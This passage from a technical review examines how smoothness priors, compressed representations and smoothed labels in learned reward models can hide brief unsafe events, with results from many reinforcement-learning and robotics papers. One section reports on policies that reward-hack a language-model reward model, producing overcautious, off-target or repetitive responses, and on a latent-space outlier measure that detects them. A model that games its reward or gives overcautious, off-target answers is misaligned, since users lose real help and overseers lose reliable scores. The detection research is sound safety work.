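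Spectral normalisation is one way to impose the limit. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the layer can stretch any input. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the product of the layers' constants bounds the whole network's constant. A developer can loosen or tighten the limit by rescaling one layer, as *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) does for a robot's policy network.

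A gradient penalty is less strict. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A classifier D receives state–action pairs from the expert and from the agent and learns to tell them apart, and the agent's reward comes from the classifier's output. The classifier's loss includes the term

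$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla D(s,a)\| - k)^2\big]$$

which pulls the slope towards a chosen value k. Because this is a cost and not a cap, strong enough evidence in the data can outweigh it. It also applies only at the sampled points, usually near the data or on straight lines between data points, as *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) points out, while spectral normalisation applies everywhere. A rare unsafe state may therefore escape the gradient penalty, but then it has probably also escaped the training data.

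The evidence for these limits is strong. Blondé and colleagues found that a classifier without any Lipschitz constraint performed worst of the alternatives they tested, and they concluded that their method needs the constraint to learn anything on ordinary hardware. They also discuss a larger study of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which explicit Lipschitz limits were always among the best options, although weight decay and dropout, which encourage smoothness indirectly, could often match them.

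The agent chooses actions using a second network that estimates the total future reward of each action, and this network has difficulty representing sharp changes in the reward. Blondé and colleagues prove that without limits on the reward's variation, the variation of these estimates can explode. Even if the reward model assigns a brief event a sharp penalty of −10 at one state, the penalty might therefore reach the policy in blurred form. A monitor that reads the reward model directly doesn't have this problem, so it has less to gain from smoothing.

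Developers do not have to apply the same limit everywhere. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) argues that a global cap on the slope of the network that estimates future reward is stronger than necessary and can reduce what the network can express. The paper instead proposes limiting the slope only around inputs where predictions are uncertain. A similar approach in a reward model could leave safety boundaries steep, provided the developer knows where they are.

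### Embeddings learned from neighbouring moments

Even if the smoothness prior allows a steep slope, two states with the same embedding must get the same score. Many embeddings come from self-supervised learning, which takes its training signal from the data itself instead of from human labels. For recordings of behaviour, an obvious training task is to predict each moment from the one before it.

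*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses this signal in a method called REED. An encoder maps a state and an action to an embedding, and a simple second network uses it to predict the embedding of the next state. One version of the loss is minus the cosine similarity between prediction and target. The other is contrastive, so the prediction must also match the true next state more closely than it matches other states. The encoder learns from every transition the agent experiences, labelled or not. A linear layer, trained on preferences, then converts the embedding into a reward. The reward gap between two state–action pairs is therefore at most the norm of that layer's weights times the distance between their embeddings, which is again a Lipschitz bound.

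Such an encoder can distinguish some brief events. The commands to open and close a gripper may be numerically close, but if one drops the glass and the other doesn't, the next states differ and so should the embeddings. The encoder is more likely to miss differences between actions when the consequences appear later. Leaving a valve slightly open and closing it fully lead to almost the same next state, so training does little to separate their embeddings.

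REED's main benefit is that it needs fewer labels. The next table compares it with PEBBLE, the preference-learning method it builds on. A value of 1 means that, averaged over training, the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward. The REED column shows the better of REED's two versions for the walker and the cheetah, and the cosine version for the quadruped.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
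|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Quadruped, walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Metcalf and colleagues say that 50 labels with REED perform as well as 500 without it. That is roughly right for the walker, but it understates REED's benefit on the quadruped and overstates it on the cheetah. The contrastive version's result on the quadruped is uncertain. The earlier paper *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) reports it as 0.83. The later paper's table reports 0.31, though its abstract still cites 83%. Even without that result, REED clearly beats PEBBLE at 50 labels on all three tasks.

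These tasks reveal little about rare events. Walking and running are repetitive, and a simulated labeller compared 50-step segments by their total reward. An embedding that captures the gait is enough to rank most segments, and one bad step hardly changes the average return, which is the table's measure of success. A fair test would need an action that is rare, harmful and similar to a common safe one.

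The manipulation tasks come closer to showing what can go wrong. In several of them, consecutive observations were so similar that the cosine version of REED collapsed, with the encoder giving every state the same embedding and ignoring the action. No reward built on that embedding can assign different values to safe and unsafe actions, whatever the labels. The contrastive version avoided the collapse because it also pushes the embeddings of other states away. With 2,500 labels it reached 0.49 on a button-pressing task, against 0.37 for PEBBLE. But it only separates states that appear in the training batches, which seldom include rare unsafe states.

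VIP, a method for learning rewards from video, makes the reward itself a distance in the embedding. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained it on videos of people doing everyday activities. The encoder φ receives single frames and learns to place neighbouring frames close together, with a distance to the last frame that shrinks steadily. A user then specifies a robot task with an image g of the goal, and the reward for moving from frame o to the next frame o′ is

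$$R = \|\phi(o) - \phi(g)\| - \|\phi(o') - \phi(g)\|$$

By the triangle inequality, this reward's magnitude can't exceed ‖φ(o′) − φ(o)‖, the distance the embedding moved. If a glass slips from a gripper and the encoder places the frames before and after the slip close together, the penalty has to be small. Even a large movement doesn't guarantee a penalty. When a bowl cracks on its way to the table, the embedding may change a lot, but the reward is zero if the new embedding is as far from the goal image's embedding as the old one was.

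Ma and colleagues treat the absence of sudden drops as a strength. On recordings of a real robot, VIP gave fewer negative rewards than R3M, an earlier embedding trained on the same videos, and almost no extreme rewards, positive or negative. Since the recordings were demonstrations, most negative rewards were probably mistakes, and giving fewer of them was an improvement. The comparison can't show how VIP would score an accident.

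VIP's reward improved policies. When a planner searched for actions with high VIP reward in a simulated kitchen, more search raised its success rate from about 30% to 44%. With rival embeddings, more search often made the results worse because the planner exploited errors in the reward. On a real robot with about 20 demonstrations per task, VIP's reward led to nine successful towel folds in ten attempts, while R3M's led to none. The two embeddings differ in more than smoothness, so smoothness may not account for the whole difference. A VIP encoder trained only on the 20 demonstrations failed on every task, and a hardware safety check stopped the robot in most of those attempts. The check did not depend on the learned reward, so an error in the embedding could not disable it.

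### Latent spaces pulled towards a fixed distribution

Labels from many people often contradict one another, and a flexible reward model fluctuates as it tries to fit them all. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, addressed this with a strong constraint on the representation. Their encoder turns each state and action into a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point, and a decoder computes the reward from a random draw. The loss is

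$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preferences}} + 100 \times \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how much the Gaussian for a given input differs from a standard Gaussian. If it were zero for every input, all inputs would have the same distribution and the reward could not depend on the input. Xue and colleagues state that a large weight on the divergence makes the latent distributions of different inputs similar and narrows the range of rewards.

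For a one-step event, the penalty for separating it from safe steps can exceed the benefit. Take two segments of 50 steps that differ only in one unsafe step. Moving the latent distribution of that step two standard deviations away from the reference adds 2 to its KL divergence. Averaged over the 100 steps and multiplied by 100, that adds 2 to the loss. Going from a coin toss to certainty about the comparison reduces the loss by at most log 2, or 0.69. A move of one standard deviation adds only 0.5, but the two distributions then overlap so much that a single draw would identify the unsafe step just 69% of the time. The loss is therefore lowest when the unsafe step stays close to the safe ones. A longer event adds a penalty for every extra step, but an event that many comparisons depend on in different contexts may share features that make the separation worthwhile.

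Xue and colleagues also combine several reward models in a way that partly offsets this. For each input, they give more weight to models whose latent distribution is further from the reference, because they take those models to have more specific information. If one of three models moves the unsafe step two standard deviations from the reference and the other two leave it there, that model gets 79% of the weight, compared with a third in a plain average.

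The experiments by Xue and colleagues favour the strong constraint. One hundred simulated annotators, who made errors and differed in how short-sighted they were, labelled segments from six tasks. On the running cheetah, the true return rose from about 200 with a constraint weight of 1 to about 400 with a weight of 10 and nearly 600 with a weight of 100. The range of predicted rewards shrank from between −0.6 and 0.15 to between −0.5 and 0, but Xue and colleagues report that the rewards also became more distinct, with high values only for really good actions. So a compressed latent space still keeps the distinctions that explain many labels, which for running are differences in speed and posture.

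Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply the same kind of constraint to language models. Their method, InfoRM, uses an information bottleneck, which keeps what helps to predict people's preferences and discards as much else as possible. The input is a prompt with a whole response. A language model encodes it as a Gaussian, a small network computes the reward, and training maximises

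$$\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) - \beta \sum \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength of the bottleneck and the sum runs over both responses. The main target is irrelevant detail such as length, which ordinary reward models often mistake for quality. InfoRM improved accuracy on four benchmarks unlike its training data, by between 0.4 and 6.2 percentage points for each of four language models, and roughly matched the ordinary reward model on familiar data.

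Whether a detail counts as irrelevant depends on the labels. Two long answers to a medical question may be identical except for one dangerous dose. If annotators rarely noticed such errors, the dose did not help predict their choices, and training encourages the bottleneck to discard it. An ordinary reward model would be more likely to retain the dose in its representation, but the labels would not train it any more strongly to lower the score.

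### Finding outliers in a compressed space

Compression can also make unusual outputs easier to spot. Miao and colleagues looked at reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores from the reward model without doing what people want. They encoded responses from the language model before reinforcement learning, computed their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measured how far each later response s lay from them:

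$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures a shift in each direction in units of that direction's standard deviation. A shift of 1 counts as 10 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only as 0.2 where the standard deviation is 5. Two responses can therefore be close by ordinary distance, and get similar scores from a smooth reward model, even though only one is an outlier by Mahalanobis distance.

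Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further out in InfoRM's latent space than normal ones. This result depended on the compression. In the latent space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. Ordinary distance and cosine similarity also failed to separate hacked from normal responses in InfoRM's space. Subtracting a multiple of D_M from the reward during training also improved the policy. On harmlessness prompts with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the new policy's responses in 39% of comparisons and those of a policy trained with InfoRM alone in 16%, with the rest tied.

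This is good evidence that a smooth reward model can contain a useful warning that its score does not show. It is weaker evidence about brief events, because the hacked responses were overcautious, off-target or repetitive, and such faults usually affect much of a response. The distance also reflects only what the encoder keeps, so if the bottleneck discards the dangerous dose, the response containing it lies among the normal ones.

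Miao and colleagues flag a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of normal responses would lie as far out. The same threshold, applied to each step of a 100-step trajectory, would produce about one false alarm per safe run. To track reward hacking during training, they report the share of responses flagged, which rises sharply when a policy changes its general behaviour. One more flagged response in a thousand raises that share by only 0.1 percentage points, so a developer looking for single unsafe actions would have to inspect the flagged responses individually.

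## Labels and training targets that smooth without a penalty

A reward model can learn a smooth function even if its loss has no smoothness term and its representation keeps every detail. The labels may cover many steps at once, the sample may leave out the step that matters, or the developer may spread the target over neighbouring steps. All three can hide a brief event, but in three robotics tasks, spreading the target made a reward model respond to rare events it had previously missed.

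### What segments and skipped frames leave out

As in the 100-step example, a label for a whole segment does not identify the bad step, so the model also scores harmless steps lower until they appear in clips with good labels. It wrongly marks down more steps when clips take their labels from longer recordings. D-REX, an earlier method that Crowley and colleagues build on, ranks whole runs and then compares short snippets of them, so a snippet from the worse run counts as worse whatever happens in it. Crowley and colleagues object that the success of a whole run does not necessarily apply to any one snippet. Suppose a 1,000-step run ranks lower only because of one unsafe step. A random 25-step snippet contains that step about 2.5% of the time. From the other 97.5% of snippets, the model learns that ordinary steps are bad.

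If people judge each clip on its own, the labels are fairer, but few clips contain the event. If the event occurs in 1% of runs, 1,000 random clips contain it 0.25 times on average, and there is a 78% chance that none of them do. A developer would need about 12,000 clips for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

With the one-in-40 sampling that Crowley and colleagues use for whole runs, a 1,000-step run has 25 samples, and the chance that they include the unsafe step is again 2.5%. But the labels now reflect events that the samples omit. Among 1,000 runs, about ten contain the event, and a judge who watched the full recordings would mark all ten down. On average, the samples include the unsafe step in only 0.25 of those ten runs. In the rest, the model has to fit the low rank using only the steps it receives, which spreads the penalty over harmless behaviour.

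Skipping frames does less damage when an event lasts or leaves a trace. Twenty-five samples spread over the run catch a 20-step event half the time, while 25 consecutive steps overlap with it only about 4.5% of the time. A broken glass stays on the floor, so later samples still show it. In Atari games, as Crowley and colleagues point out, each observation already combines four consecutive frames, so D-REX lost nothing by keeping every fourth observation.

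### Spreading a return over the steps that earned it

Some methods spread the outcome over the steps deliberately. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, studied tasks in which the agent receives its whole reward at the end of a run. They replaced it with a guidance reward for every step:

$$r_g(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)} \sum_{\tau \ni (s,a)} R(\tau)$$

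Here R(τ) is the return of a past trajectory τ, the sum is over the trajectories that include action a in state s, and N(s, a) is the number of those trajectories. All steps in a trajectory receive equal credit, and each step then receives the average of its credits across these trajectories.

Whether a one-step event survives averaging depends on how often the runs share their steps. Suppose 100 runs are identical except that one includes an unsafe action and returns −10, while the others return 0. The unsafe action occurs only in that run, so its guidance reward is the run's full return, −10. The ordinary steps occur in all 100 runs, so each gets the average return, −0.1. Averaging locates the event almost perfectly here, even though no label marked where it was.

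It works less well when harm comes from a combination of actions. Gangwani and colleagues work through a case with two successive choices, in which only one of the four combinations changes the return. In a version with a penalty instead of a reward, the agent could choose whether to open a gas valve and then whether to strike a spark. If the penalty is 10 for doing both and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common, then opening the valve and striking the spark are each assigned −5. An agent would learn to avoid both, even when one alone would be harmless and useful.

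In continuous tasks, an agent almost never visits the same state twice. Gangwani and colleagues therefore give each recorded step the return of its own run, with no averaging. Every step of the unsafe run then has the same target, so the target doesn't drop at the unsafe step. They rely on the network that estimates future reward to average over similar inputs, so the event stands out only if the network can distinguish the unsafe step from similar steps in safe runs.

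They also rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, using the best and worst returns so far, so a very large penalty can hide a moderate one. For example, if one disastrous run returns −1,000 and the best run returns 0, a run with a −10 accident scores 0.99.

The method made learning from delayed rewards much easier. On a simulated hopping robot, the reinforcement-learning algorithm TD3 scored 235 with the original end-of-run reward and 2,981 with guidance rewards. Gangwani and colleagues warn that guidance rewards may lead the agent to settle on a poor solution if past behaviour covers too little of the task. Their experiments measured total reward per run, so they do not show whether the policies avoided rare accidents.

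### Why a model may leave out a rare reward

Researchers spread a return over many steps when they don't know which step earned it. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found in *DreamSmooth* that smoothing rewards helped even though they had the correct reward for every step. They studied model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a simulator of its environment and a reward model, then uses imagined runs to choose or improve its actions. In one task, a robot receives a large reward when a block first touches a bin. The frames just before and after the contact look almost the same, so the reward model can predict roughly, but not exactly, when the reward comes.

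Let the reward be 1 at one step and 0 elsewhere. A model that predicts 0 throughout has a squared error of 1. A model that predicts the full reward one step early is wrong twice, once where it predicts a reward that isn't there and once where it misses the real one:

$$(1 - 0)^2 + (0 - 1)^2 = 2$$

Predicting a full spike gives a higher expected loss than predicting no reward, unless the model places the spike at the right step more than half the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model minimises its loss by omitting the reward.

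That is slightly too strong for squared error, because the model can spread its prediction across the possible steps. If nine steps are equally likely, the best prediction is 1/9 at each of them, with an expected error of 0.89. This is only 11% lower than the error from predicting zero everywhere, so the training signal for learning the event is weak. With absolute error, the best prediction is zero at all nine steps. In the experiments, absolute error did much worse than squared error.

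The scale of the target also affects how much total reward the model predicts. Lee and colleagues compared loss functions with the model trained on a logarithmic scale, which keeps large rewards from dominating. On that scale, hedging over nine steps turns a single reward of 300 into about 0.9 per step, or 8 in total, if the other rewards are zero.

DreamSmooth replaces each reward with a weighted average of its neighbours before the reward model trains on it:

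$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_i f_i = 1$$

The weights f form the smoothing kernel. Lee and colleagues tested three kernels. This table lists the settings they usually used and how each kernel would change a one-step penalty of −10.

| Kernel | Setting | Steps that share the event | Score at the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σ = 3 | both sides | −1.3 |
| Uniform | 9 steps | four on each side | −1.1 |
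| Exponential moving average | α = 0.3 | the event and later steps | −7 |

The last figure follows their code. Their formula gives the smoothing parameter the opposite role, which would leave −3.

With the Gaussian kernel, a prediction one step off has only 5% of the squared error of predicting nothing, and predictions remain better than nothing until they are about five steps off. If the reward is equally likely to fall on any of nine steps, the best prediction removes 75% of the squared error, compared with 11% without the kernel. This gives a much stronger training signal, although the prediction's peak falls slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10. On the logarithmic scale, the peak rises from 0.9 to about 28 for a reward of 300.

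### What DreamSmooth gained and where it did harm

Lee and colleagues added the kernels to DreamerV3, a leading model-based method at the time, and tested it on four tasks with rare rewards. A robot arm had to complete three subtasks at a desk in order, a robot hand had to turn a block to a series of orientations, and a wheel loader had to dump rocks into a truck. The fourth task was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements. In the desk task, the reward for an ordinary step ranged from about 0 to 10, and each completed subtask added 300.

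Without smoothing, DreamerV3's reward model missed many of the rare rewards, and the robot at the desk learned the first task and then got stuck. Gaussian and uniform smoothing clearly improved learning speed and final performance on the three robotics tasks, though with only three training runs per condition. On standard benchmarks with rewards that are easy to predict, smoothing made little difference. *RMIO* (2024) has since applied Gaussian smoothing to the reward shared by a team of agents.

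Lee and colleagues tested other explanations on the desk tasks. Larger reward networks hardly helped, so capacity was not the problem. Drawing half of the training sequences from those that contained a rare reward did help, but the robot still learned more slowly than with smoothing. This suggests that scarcity was part of the problem, and uncertain timing probably accounts for much of the rest. Smoothing helped with DreamerV3's own loss, which classifies rewards into ranges, and also with absolute and squared error.

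In Crafter, the agent performed worse with Gaussian or uniform smoothing than with none, even though the reward model detected 15 of 19 achievements more often with smoothing. The detection rates overstate the benefit of smoothing, because the model only had to predict more than half of the target for a detection to count. For a lone reward of 1, that meant a prediction above 0.5 without smoothing, but only about 0.07 after Gaussian smoothing.

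Lee and colleagues suspected that a symmetric kernel would cause false positives because it trains the model to predict rewards that the agent has not yet earned. They tested this with one-sided uniform kernels. The kernel that used only past rewards did best, followed by the symmetric one and then the one that used only future rewards. The kernels that used future rewards also led the model to predict rewards that never came. For a penalty, the equivalent error is a warning of an accident that does not happen. The warning may be useful if the robot was about to drop the glass, but it is a false alarm if nothing distinguished those steps from ordinary ones.

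### What the theorems guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing with past rewards alone leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They rewrite the smoothed reward as the original reward plus potential shaping terms, which cancel out over a run. The proof requires the state to include the history, because the smoothed reward at each moment depends on earlier rewards.

A kernel that uses future rewards makes the current reward depend on what the policy does next. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no theoretical guarantee covers this case. They offer a second theorem, which they describe as an intuitive explanation. Under this theorem, if smoothing preserves the return of every trajectory, the policy with the best smoothed return also has the best original return.

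Neither argument quite holds at the end of an episode, where crashes often happen. The code for the Gaussian kernel fills the space beyond the last step by repeating the last reward. Without discounting, a penalty of −10 at the last step then adds up to about −17.5 after smoothing. If the recording runs for one more step after the crash, the total is only −6.9. With the moving average, a penalty at the last step has no later steps to spread to, so the total is −7. A developer can fix this by adding harmless steps at the end before smoothing, or by rescaling the kernel there.

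Even where the theorems hold, they apply only to the optimal policy under the smoothed rewards. They do not guarantee that the reward model learns those rewards, or that a monitor with a fixed threshold detects a penalty that has shrunk from −10 to −1.3.

### Smoothing the label or penalising the output

DreamSmooth smooths the labels and lets the model fit them freely, whereas the penalties on change over time apply to the model's output and leave the labels unchanged. The two can give nearly the same result if every step has a label and the model can score each step freely. Under these conditions, a squared-difference penalty is equivalent to smoothing the labels with a kernel that decays exponentially on both sides. With λ = 14, it reduces a one-step drop of −10 to −1.3, as the Gaussian kernel does.

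The two methods respond differently to extra evidence. If the developer gives errors at the unsafe step 100 times the usual weight, the score there under the output penalty moves from −1.3 to −9.4, because the error now counts for more than the penalty on a sharp change. With the smoothed label, the score stays at −1.3 because the label itself is −1.3. Smoothing the label therefore reduces the depth permanently, but by a known factor that a developer can allow for when setting an alarm. Under an output penalty, the remaining depth depends on λ, on the amount of data and on the rest of the loss.

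Label smoothing and an output penalty also differ when the model is unsure. Label smoothing gives the model more steps with a nonzero target, so it has more chances to learn that something happened. An output penalty adds no such steps and penalizes the model for responding to the one that exists. But label smoothing requires a known label for each step. DreamSmooth gets these labels from the environment, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons has only a judgement on the whole segment, so a developer who does not know which step was unsafe has no step label to smooth.

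Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes*, tested an output penalty in model-based learning. Their penalty is

$$\max_{\|s - \tilde s\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big(R(s,a) - R(\tilde s,a)\big)^2$$

where R is the learned reward and s̃ is a slightly altered state. It makes the reward similar for similar states, not for neighbouring time steps. Wang and colleagues apply it only around the highest predicted rewards, and only after the reward model has become reasonably accurate. They compared this with no penalty and with a penalty from the start of training.

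| Task | No penalty | Penalty added later | Penalty from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform game | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Shooting at a goal | 30.1 | 32.2 | 28.2 |
| Catching a target | 8.1 | 8.5 | −10.3 |
| Moving with eight actuators | 6.4 | 6.2 | −36.3 |

Adding the smoothness penalty later in training changed scores little compared with the variation between runs, but applying it from the start ruined learning on the last two tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model is still badly wrong early in training, so smoothing can assign positive rewards to incorrect actions. DreamSmooth smoothed its labels from the first episode without causing such a collapse in the robotics tasks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and kinds of smoothness differ.

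Wang and colleagues attribute the slight loss with eight actuators to negative rewards, because even the highest rewards there were below zero and smoothing made the agent seek out bad states. But the scores varied by 6 to 8 points between runs, so a loss of 0.2 points is not evidence of harm. Their penalty would not affect most one-step accidents unless the unsafe state lies very close to a highly rewarded one.

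### Do the gains carry over to rare penalties?

The timing argument applies to negative rewards as well as positive ones, because squared error is the same for either sign. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) describes the problem for a lost point in Pong. From one early frame and a list of planned actions, neither a person nor a model can predict the exact step at which the player will miss the ball. The paper's solution is to predict the sum of the rewards over the next several steps. The exact timing then matters less, and if the point is worth 1, the sum is still −1, whereas a nine-step average would have reduced it to −0.11.

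As an agent learns to earn a rare reward, the reward model gets more examples of it, but as an agent learns to avoid a rare penalty, the model gets fewer. Smoothing cannot make up for missing examples. *SLOPE* (2026) added DreamSmooth's smoothing to MoDem, another model-based learner, on tasks whose only reward was a rare one for success, and found no significant gain.

Nobody seems to have repeated the DreamSmooth experiments with penalties instead of rewards. The closest test is by Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. They recorded simulated driving and robot-arm runs, cut each unsafe run at its first violation and assigned that step a cost of 1. They trained a network to predict, from the run so far, whether it would end in a violation. The new cost of each step is the rise in that prediction, with a correction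 at the end that makes the costs add up to 1.

If the predictions over five steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.95, the costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the last of which includes a correction of 0.05. Unlike a fixed kernel, this method puts most of the cost where the danger became apparent. The violation keeps only a fifth of its cost and no step costs more than 0.4, so an alarm set at a step cost of 0.5 would never fire. An alarm set at a prediction of 0.5 would fire one step before the violation.

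Policies trained on the redistributed costs violated the safety rule roughly a fifth as often, and Gelo and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of return. When they moved the violation labels by up to 15 steps in either direction, their method degraded less than training on the original single-step costs. This is good evidence that spreading a one-step penalty can make a policy safer. But the recorded drivers ignored safety and crashed often, so violations were not rare in the data. The danger also built up gradually, as it did for the simulated car in the office. Gelo and colleagues caution that the costs reflect statistical association and so identify risky situations, but not necessarily the actions that caused the harm.

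Hospital data provide a test with rarer events. In *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022) trained a model to warn of circulatory failure in intensive care up to 12 hours ahead. Only 4.3% of time points fell within 12 hours of a failure. The usual label jumps from 0 to 1 at the 12-hour mark, although a patient's condition hardly changes at that moment. Yèche and colleagues replaced the jump with a curve that starts to rise 24 hours before the failure and reaches 1 when it occurs. At a threshold where half of the positive predictions were correct, their model missed 152 of 2,045 failures on average, compared with 303 for the closest method designed for early prediction and roughly 220 for the best method from survival analysis.

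Their curve blurs the start of the warning period but keeps the full label next to the event, whereas DreamSmooth's Gaussian kernel lowers the label most at the event. Ordinary label smoothing, which moves every label slightly away from 0 or 1 regardless of time, brought almost no improvement. Giving the rare positive labels more weight made the results worse by increasing false alarms. In a simulated navigation task, however, *SafeDreamer* (2023) found that giving unsafe steps more weight might help reduce violations.

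A model of rare harm can also be useful without smoothed labels. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a cost predictor on unsmoothed labels and relies on the predictor to spread its uncertainty over several consecutive states. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained a similar predictor on unit losses in StarCraft battles; these losses are rare and irreversible. In one task, agents that weighted the predicted cost as heavily as the reward had less than half the losses of agents that ignored it, and they won more battles. However, no method they tested met a limit of zero losses.

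## Robot progress models and the setbacks they miss

Many robot reward models are progress reward models, which estimate how far a task has advanced, usually from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. Nobody records such estimates while a robot works, so developers commonly base the training labels on elapsed time. These labels rise in a straight line and therefore need no smoothing.

### Elapsed time as a label

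Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a progress model called Robometer on more than a million recordings of robots and people. For frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames, the target is

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

This label rises by 1/T at every frame and never falls. Its second difference is always zero, so it is a straight line, as a fit would be under an infinitely strong penalty on second differences. Enough data can outweigh a finite smoothness penalty, but these labels are themselves straight lines, so adding demonstrations labeled the same way only reinforces that shape.

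A policy usually learns from the change in progress. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, add this term to the task's own reward:

$$\gamma\, p_{t+1} - p_t$$

If we ignore the discount factor γ, which is slightly below 1, every step of a 100-step demonstration earns 0.01. Suppose a cup slips out of the gripper at step 60 and true progress falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The correct reward for that step is −0.4. A model that follows elapsed time gives 0.01 for that step and for each step while the cup lies on the table. Nie and colleagues object that such rewards credit the actions that caused the lost progress.

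The assumption is reasonable for the demonstrations. Skilled operators rarely drop anything, so later frames are usually closer to completion. The labels also take no extra work to produce, which matters with a million recordings. The assumption becomes a problem when the model scores a policy that is still learning, because that policy's attempts stall and go backwards.

Some developers create artificial setbacks by playing part of a successful video in reverse. Robometer's training includes such videos, with progress targets that fall during the reversed part. In unfamiliar scenes, the gap between the final scores of successful and failed runs was 0.32 with these videos and 0.15 without them. But when a video of a gripper lifting a glass is reversed, the glass and the target go down as slowly as they went up, whereas a glass that slips can reach the floor within a few frames.

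### Accidents scored as progress

The three models that Tian and colleagues tested had different sources of knowledge, which helps in diagnosing why their scores rose while a lid hit a bowl. One of them, ReWiND, trains on the loss

$$\sum_t \Big[\big(r_t - \tfrac{t}{T}\big)^2 + \big(r_t^-\big)^2\Big]$$

where r is its score for a successful video and r⁻ its score for an artificial failure, made by altering a successful one. The second, Dopamine, is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) fine-tuned on progress labels that come from heuristics. The third, GVL, involves no training on robot progress at all. It asks an existing model, in this case GPT-5, to estimate how complete the task is in each frame, and the method normally shuffles the frames so that their order gives nothing away.

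GVL and ReWiND were the two models whose scores kept rising while nuts spilled beside a plate. The clock label is an obvious possible cause of ReWiND's error, but it can't explain GVL's, because GVL never trained on it.

When a lid bumps a bowl on its way to the table, the lid is still as close to the table as before, so a correct progress score need not fall. The instruction forbade touching the bowl, so a person would mark the run down, but a progress scale from 0 to 1 has no obvious place for that violation. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore computes a reward from changes in progress and final success, and subtracts separate penalties for the kinds of failure its model detects.

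The models agreed with human rankings most on picking and placing and less on reorienting objects and pouring (in the low to mid 0.6 range). On tool use, their agreement was little better than guessing. Part of the disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues pool the frame scores by adding them up. If a model reproduced the clock label exactly, a run of 100 frames would total 50.5 and a run of 120 frames would total 60.5, so the slower run would rank higher whatever happened in it.

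Their remedy was to show GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining anything. They tried three kinds:

- Written descriptions of typical failures, which they distilled from evaluators' comments, brought little or no improvement.
- Descriptions with images from real failed runs improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing, pushing and pulling.
- Adding a frame-by-frame reward for the failed run improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

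Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of runs ten times, kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, and gave GVL the worse run's scores as an example. Nobody labelled the frames by hand. In one test, a robot dropped its wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when GVL had received such an example.

This is good evidence that missing examples of failure matter, since the model's weights stayed the same. However, the examples came from the same tasks as the test runs, so the gains apply where somebody has already recorded and judged a failure. An example with a falling reward also shows both what a failure looks like and that a score may drop.

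### What 27 models do when a task goes backwards

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (November 2026), Liang, Lin and colleagues built a much larger test, RRM-Bench-1K. It consists of 1,117 videos of real robots, controlled by learned policies, attempting 52 tasks, with all their failures and retries. Annotators marked when each required condition became true and when it stopped being true, and a program turned these marks into a reference score over time. This score falls at least once in more than half of the runs.

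The test compares frames one second apart. Whenever the reference changes between them, the model's score should move in the same direction, and an unchanged score counts as a miss. Recall is the share of true falls in progress that the model scores as falls, precision is the share of the model's falls that are real, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The test excludes accidents that are reversed within the second between two frames, so the results cover only setbacks that last.

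Only about one change in ten is a fall, so a model that always predicted a fall would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of about 0.18. Of the 18 specialised reward models that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested with a single camera, five had a lower F1 than that. The best of the 18, VLAC-Cut, reached 0.27. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score of all 27 models, 0.37.

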